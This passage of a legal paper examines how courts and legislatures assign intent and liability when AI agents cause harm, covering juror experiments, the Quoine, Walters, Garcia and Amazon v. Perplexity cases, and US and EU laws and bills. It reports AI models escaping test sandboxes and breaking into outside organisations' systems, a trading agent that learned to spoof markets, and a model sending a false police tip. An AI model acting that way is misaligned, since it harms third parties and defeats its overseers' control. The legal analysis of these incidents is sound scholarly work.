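The middle row matches the case of the trader who asked only for profit, and participants blamed the AI considerably more than the person who gave the instruction. This is compatible with the potato study, because the robot there polluted the water as a side effect of farming, whereas this AI chose a crime as its method. In another of their experiments, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, and people saw the human as more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing.

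Blaming the AI could cost victims money, because an AI system cannot pay them. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 mock jurors to divide the fault for accidents such as an AI system deleting a company's data. Of the 190 whose answers passed a check, 36% gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. The experimenters then explained that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than to the firm that deployed it. Much of this shift came from scaling up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 27% of cases the user or the victim received more than a proportional share. One participant first gave the deployer 40%, the AI 15% and the victim 10%, then gave the deployer 30% and the victim 25%.

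These experiments concerned accidents, so they provide no direct evidence about intent. They do suggest that telling jurors an agent acted on purpose is risky, because jurors seem quite willing to believe it and some may then blame the firm less. A judge who admitted evidence of an agent's purpose would need to explain clearly whether that purpose counts as the firm's. None of the experiments tested whether such an instruction works or how jurors respond to a goal-directedness score.

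### Three possible uses

**Foreseeability.** The least demanding use of a behavioural measure is to show that a firm could have foreseen the harm. Philosophical doubts about goals hardly matter here, because the test only has to show how agents like this one tend to behave. Byrd's detector, for example, does not measure goals. But if the developer had run it before release and the agent had scored highly, neither the developer nor a firm that saw the result could claim the spoofing was unforeseeable.

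To find out whether a test is good enough for this purpose, researchers should record many agents' scores before release and compare them with the agents' later behaviour. If high scorers cause no more trouble than low scorers, a firm had no reason to pay attention to the test. In a particular case, the plaintiff would also have to show that the firm knew the result or should have run the test. Such evidence could prove negligence, and perhaps recklessness if someone read the result and ignored it, but not spoofing.

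A legislature could attach a duty or a presumption to a score. A firm whose agent scored above some limit might have to keep full logs and have a person review the orders each day. In a civil case, the law might presume that such an agent's cancelled orders were spoofs unless the firm showed otherwise. Drink-driving limits work in much the same way. The law can use them, even though some people over the limit drive tolerably well, because the test is cheap and repeatable and the driver can't easily fake the result.

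For behavioural measures to serve as evidence of intent, different laboratories would need to get similar scores for the same agent, and small changes in a test's wording should not move an agent across the threshold. A pilot in one market could show whether firms lowered the scores by making their agents behave better or just by training them to pass. The acceptable error rate depends on how the scores are used, because wrongly requiring a firm to keep logs does little harm, while wrongly presuming that it spoofed may make it lose a lawsuit. In criminal trials, *Sandstrom* would rule out any presumption of intent that jurors had to follow.

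The most ambitious use of a behavioural measure would be to satisfy a statute's requirement of intent. Experiments alone could not justify this, because a court or legislature would first have to decide that a pattern of behaviour can *be* intent, even without a mind behind it, and that the agent's intent counts as the firm's. If intent requires a conscious mind, even a perfect behavioural test would not be a test of intent.

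If the law did accept behaviour as intent, researchers could test whether the behavioural measures are accurate enough by building several hundred trading agents, some that spoof and some that cancel just as often for honest reasons, and asking independent experts to sort them without knowing which is which. The experts would also have to succeed in unfamiliar markets and with agents trained to fool them. Their error rate would give a court some idea of how much weight to put on the result. At present, an expert could usefully tell jurors how the firm's agent behaved when its large orders were certain to fill, but should not tell them that it intended to cancel.

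## What courts and legislatures have done when AI agents act

Writers on AI agents disagree about how much harm existing law fails to cover. Peterson and Nolette expect some agents to commit frauds for which prosecutors cannot convict anyone, while Gervais and Nay think courts can handle most civil cases by extending rules they already have. Courts have decided several disputes over actions that software took without a human choosing them, and legislatures have passed or proposed laws for such cases. The results depend a good deal on whether the claim requires proof of intent.

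### A programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what a trading program's owner "knew" about trades that no human had seen. B2C2 traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange using a program designed by one of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen. If the program lacked market data, it used extreme preset prices, including 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency. In April 2017, a mistake by Quoine cut off its own supply of prices, and most orders disappeared from the exchange. Quoine's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price.

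Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that its customers had been mistaken about the price. Such a mistake can make a contract void if the other side knew about it, but nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over.

The court held that it should look at the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he had foreseen that anyone trading at those prices would be doing so by mistake, and had written the program to take advantage of that. By four to one, the judges found that he had not, so Quoine had no right to reverse the trades.

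The majority's method resembles the reasoning in *Coscia*, where the trader's earlier plan supplied the intent for every order his software sent. It suits a program that always responds to the same inputs in the same way, as B2C2's did. The trial judge left open how to treat an AI system that could be said to have a mind of its own. If a court applied the majority's test to the trading agent that taught itself to spoof, it would examine the developer's state of mind and find no intent to spoof, because the developer never thought about spoofing.

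Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. This test works equally well for a fixed program and a learning agent because it does not depend on what anyone foresaw. It also removes the advantage that the majority gave to a firm whose program trades unattended. But it replaces a question about knowledge with one about reasonableness, which a court could not do in a criminal spoofing trial without rewriting the offence.

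### Chatbots, falsehood and design

American courts also looked for fault in people when Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation. ChatGPT replied that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the organisation's money. This was false, and Walters had nothing to do with the case. Riehl soon discovered the error and never published the story.

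A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on several independent grounds. It held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT carried warnings about errors, and that Walters had suffered no actual damage. The court also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, let alone acted with actual malice, since the company had shown that it worked hard to reduce errors and warned users that some remained. Walters argued that it was careless to release a system that the company knew would sometimes invent things. The judge replied that liability on this basis would be strict liability, not negligence.

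Ayres and Balkin would probably accept the court's focus on OpenAI's conduct, since they also think it pointless to ask whether a language model acted with malice. But *Walters* suggests that a duty of reasonable care may do little for people harmed by AI systems. OpenAI produced evidence of its precautions, and Walters had no evidence that it had neglected a better one. The case has limited authority because it is one trial court's decision about a falsehood that hardly anybody read. A claimant with real losses and a good expert might do better.

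The claimant got further in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. He had spent months talking with chatbots on the Character.AI app, one of which imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Florida let most of the claims proceed. She held that the app was a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as constitutionally protected speech.

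Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The surviving claims included negligence and defective design, which would not have required Garcia to prove that anyone, human or chatbot, meant to hurt her son. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury considered those claims. *Garcia* therefore shows that a court may let a claim about an AI product's design proceed, but not that the design was defective.

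### A shopping agent on Amazon

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is the first federal appeals decision on AI agents and American hacking law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. If a user tells it to buy toilet paper, it will find some on Amazon and order it through her account. To do this, it takes screenshots of her browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

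Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not allow the company's agents in its store, but Perplexity went ahead. SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) says Perplexity also chose not to have the Assistant identify itself to websites. Identification would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, and a similar Californian law. The federal statute punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or beyond what is authorised, and obtains information. It also allows private lawsuits if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year.

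Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the Ninth Circuit held that a company's access to a website is unauthorised if it continues after a formal demand to stop, even if the site's users have willingly shared their passwords with the company. Judge Maxine Chesney thought the Perplexity case was close, but in March 2026 she ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon's store while the lawsuit continued.

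Perplexity appealed. It argued that its computers had never entered Amazon's, and that any intent to enter the password-protected pages belonged to the user, who had told the Assistant what to do. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers had actively directed the Assistant through those pages.

The judges seemed unsure at the hearing. Brittain reports in *US appeals court tests limits of 1986 computer fraud law* that Judge Eric Tung suggested the user might be handing Perplexity the key, and that Perplexity then went in. Judge John Hinderaker said that nobody had written the statute with AI in mind and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

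On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled for Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith's opinion took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and found that the user had accessed Amazon's with the help of Perplexity's Assistant. Perplexity's servers had not accessed it, because they exchanged messages only with the user's computer, and the user's browser exchanged messages with Amazon. The Assistant could not have accessed it in the legal sense, because the statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person or an organisation such as a company. However advanced the Assistant was, the opinion considered it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

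The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Congress had aimed the statute at hackers, and the judges thought Amazon's interpretation might criminalise ordinary shoppers who helped Perplexity gain access. California's law defines access more broadly, but it too concerns the *person* who accesses a computer or causes the access, so that claim was also likely to fail. The court found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak. If the Assistant chose a bad product, for example, users would presumably blame the Assistant rather than Amazon. The court lifted Chesney's order.

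### What the ruling leaves open

The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position on access, commented that difficult questions about AI "intent" turned out to be irrelevant. They were irrelevant in this case mainly because a human, the shopper, meant to enter Amazon's store. Once the court decided that she was the one who entered, it did not need to look for intent elsewhere. By contrast, nobody at the trading agent's firm wanted orders that would be cancelled.

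The judges ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win, based on the evidence so far. They said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they did not consider whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that the result could change if the AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers communicated with the website directly.

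Under that second possibility, the ruling oddly treats two companies differently when their identical shopping agents make the same purchase on the same instruction. A company that runs the agent in its own data centre is at serious risk under the hacking statute, while one that runs it in the customer's browser is not. Ropes & Gray accordingly advises AI companies to think about how they build their products. The distinction makes sense if the statute is about entering computers, much as burglary is about entering buildings. But it is a poor guide to who is responsible for what an agent does, because Perplexity's servers chose each step in either case.

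If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might sue her, despite the court's concern for users. The law professor Eric Goldman raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A shopper who breaks those terms by using an agent has probably not committed a crime, since she has permission to use her own account and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that using permitted access for an improper purpose is not enough. But she may have broken a contract, and that does not depend on what she intended.

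Contract claims can be effective. Ropes & Gray gives the example of hiQ Labs, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn and won an appeal under the same hacking statute. LinkedIn then showed that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on 18 August. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against the "rogue actions" of AI agents, and that the panel had ignored both Chesney's findings of fact and the court's own precedent. A software trade association supported the petition and, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026), complained of "profound uncertainty" about when a company that operates an agent is responsible for its actions. That complaint seems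 justified, though a court would probably have done badly if it had tried to settle the question for every kind of agent.

MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned Amazon down on 10 September and left the ruling in place. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something it had told the judges. The ruling depended on the judges' understanding of how the system worked, so it would lose much of its basis if Amazon proved that understanding false. Meanwhile, Amazon had started to block Muse, Meta's AI agent. Muse's users saw a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions the users themselves had agreed to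 as Amazon customers. Amazon has therefore moved towards contract law in both disputes.

### The July 2026 break-ins

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, an agent did roughly what its user wanted. A few weeks before the decision, agents had entered other organisations' computers without any human telling them to. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later reported that the agents had also reached other outside systems, including one belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

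Anthropic then reviewed the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026). In three incidents, a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

If a person had done these things deliberately, prosecutors would have had an obvious case. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that commentators generally think the companies probably did not violate the hacking statute, in part because it requires intentional access and no human had decided to break in. The reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* makes a prosecution even harder. If an agent is a tool, it cannot be the offender, and the people using it believed the test they were running was sealed off.

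The Morris worm of 1988 is not a good comparison for these incidents, although some people have made it. Robert Morris, a graduate student, wrote and released a program to get into computers that he had no permission to use. It spread much faster than he expected and disabled a large part of the early internet. He was convicted although he had not meant to cause any damage, and an appeals court upheld the conviction because it held that the statute required him to intend only the unauthorised access. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had not chosen Hugging Face, or any other outside system, as a target.

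It is harder to establish what they knew. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about suspicious activity, which responders traced to the agents. The staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. A prosecutor might argue that the company knew from then on what its agents were doing, but the alarm concerned suspicious activity within a network, and the break-in at another company had not yet happened. Even proof of knowledge might not be enough. In 1986, Congress changed the mental state in this part of the statute from "knowingly" to "intentionally" to reach people who clearly meant to enter a computer without permission.

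The decision to continue would be much more useful in a negligence claim. A court could ask whether a careful company would have stopped the test after the alarm, and how burdensome stopping would have been. Hugging Face might still struggle to recover purely financial losses, which negligence law in many American states covers only in limited circumstances. It could instead allege trespass to chattels, the tort of interfering with someone's property, but that again requires an intentional act. The July incidents therefore give more support to the claim that there is a gap in criminal law and intentional torts than to the claim that nobody could be liable.

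The Anthropic incidents show another difficulty with looking for intent in the agent. According to Techdirt, some of the instructions described the environment as a simulation, which was false because of a configuration error. When a model found a way out, it treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. Joseph Morissette escaped conviction for taking government bomb casings because he may honestly have thought they were abandoned. If courts inferred mental states from an agent's instructions and behaviour, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, a Claude model that "believed" the target was simulated would have a similar defence. The fault would lie with whoever set up the test. OpenAI's agents may not have had that excuse, so courts using this approach could treat two outwardly similar break-ins differently. That counts in the approach's favour, because the difference would also matter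 if the intruders were human.

Whether prosecutors bring charges may depend on factors other than legal doctrine. Techdirt quotes TechCrunch's suggestion that they would be more eager to do so if the agents had disrupted critical infrastructure or if a Chinese company had built them.

### What the US government said

The Trump administration has said that it prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making creators liable for what they build is the best guarantee of safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, also reports the doubts of legal experts. One of them, Gabriel Weil, warns that current law might hold nobody liable if an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

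Weil's warning is a serious objection to the administration's policy. Liability can replace regulation only where a court would impose it, and the hacking statute may not apply to the most worrying cases. Negligence law covers some of those cases, but *Walters* suggests that proving an AI company was careless can be difficult.

On 9 October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The Force said it would not tolerate late notification, inadequate correction or "a failure to take responsibility". The warning does not create an offence or give victims a right to sue.

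### Laws already passed

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. They keep every other defence and can still argue, for example, that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

AB 316 would give victims of the trading agent only limited help. The firm could not avoid responsibility by arguing that the agent acted autonomously. But it could still argue that spoofing requires an intent to cancel and that nobody had one. The firm would then be denying that the claimant has proved an element of the wrong, and AB 316 does not remove any elements. The statute helps most where the underlying claim is for negligence or a defective product.

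Texas took nearly the opposite approach in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which also took effect in January 2026. The Act forbids people to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. It also forbids them to develop or deploy one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but an unequal effect alone is not enough to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act.

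The relevant intent is that of the people and companies behind the system. A company that carelessly released a chatbot that drove teenagers to self-harm would not violate this part of the Act unless it had intended that result. The rule protects developers from liability for unforeseen behaviour, which was presumably its purpose. It leaves other Texas law in place but adds almost nothing to it for cases where an agent finds a harmful method that nobody chose.

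One prohibition in Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act refers to purpose but does not require it. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator who cannot prove the company's objective can therefore rely on the system's effect. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not have intended the harm.

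The wording does contain some mental language, because the manipulative or deceptive techniques must be "purposefully" so. A company might object that its system learned to manipulate people without anyone having that purpose. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system can meet this requirement without human intent, for instance because it learned manipulative techniques from its training data. The guidelines do not bind courts, and a judge could read "purposefully" more narrowly. If the Commission is right, the word describes how the system's behaviour is directed, which is close to Gervais and Nay's idea of purposeful conduct without a mind.

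Liability under the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not depend on purpose. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link, but the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

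The Directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, certain property damage and the loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so traders who lost money to the spoofing agent could not claim under it. A manufacturer may escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has excluded that defence. The defence could matter a good deal for agents whose behaviour surprises even experts.

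### Bills in Congress

The federal bills of 2025 and 2026 focus on developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings or broken promises about a product. These claims, like those that survived in *Garcia*, would not require anyone to have intended the harm.

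Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have since proposed a more specific response to agents that hack, the AI Agent Accountability Act. As Stanciuc describes it, developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill of October 2026, the CLAIM Act, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Hugging Face would have to argue about which limits were reasonable for a model under test if the Hawley-Murphy bill applied, but under Trahan's draft OpenAI could not use its precautions as a defense.

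| Law or bill | Status | Does it require intent? | Whose state of mind or conduct matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (US) | In force | Yes, to access the computer | The person or company that accesses it |
| Texas AI act | In force since January 2026 | Yes | The developer or deployer |
| AB 316 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Only if the underlying claim does | The developer, modifier or user |
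| AI Act, Article 5, on manipulation (EU) | Applies since February 2025 | No, the effect is enough | The firm that supplies or uses the system |
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | For products marketed after 9 December 2026 | No | Mainly the manufacturer, through the product's safety |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Bill, introduced in 2025 | No | Mainly the developer |
| Hawley-Murphy bill (US) | Bill, 2026 | No, but limits must be unreasonable or missing | The developer |
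| Trahan's draft (US) | Draft, October 2026 | No | The developer, however careful |

None of the laws in the table treats the agent's own intent as an element of a wrong. Legislators have so far either required intent and looked for it in people, as in Texas, or written rules that don't require it. None of these laws redefines spoofing, so the American ban would still require an intent to cancel the order.

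European law already has a rule that fits the trading agent better. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, defines market manipulation to include orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. It expressly mentions cancelled orders and algorithmic trading. A regulator can fine a firm for such orders without proving that anyone planned to cancel them. However, the EU requires member states to make manipulation a crime only when it is serious and intentional. If the firm had connected its agent to a European exchange, a regulator could therefore have fined it for the misleading orders, but a prosecutor would still have had to find a person who meant to place them.
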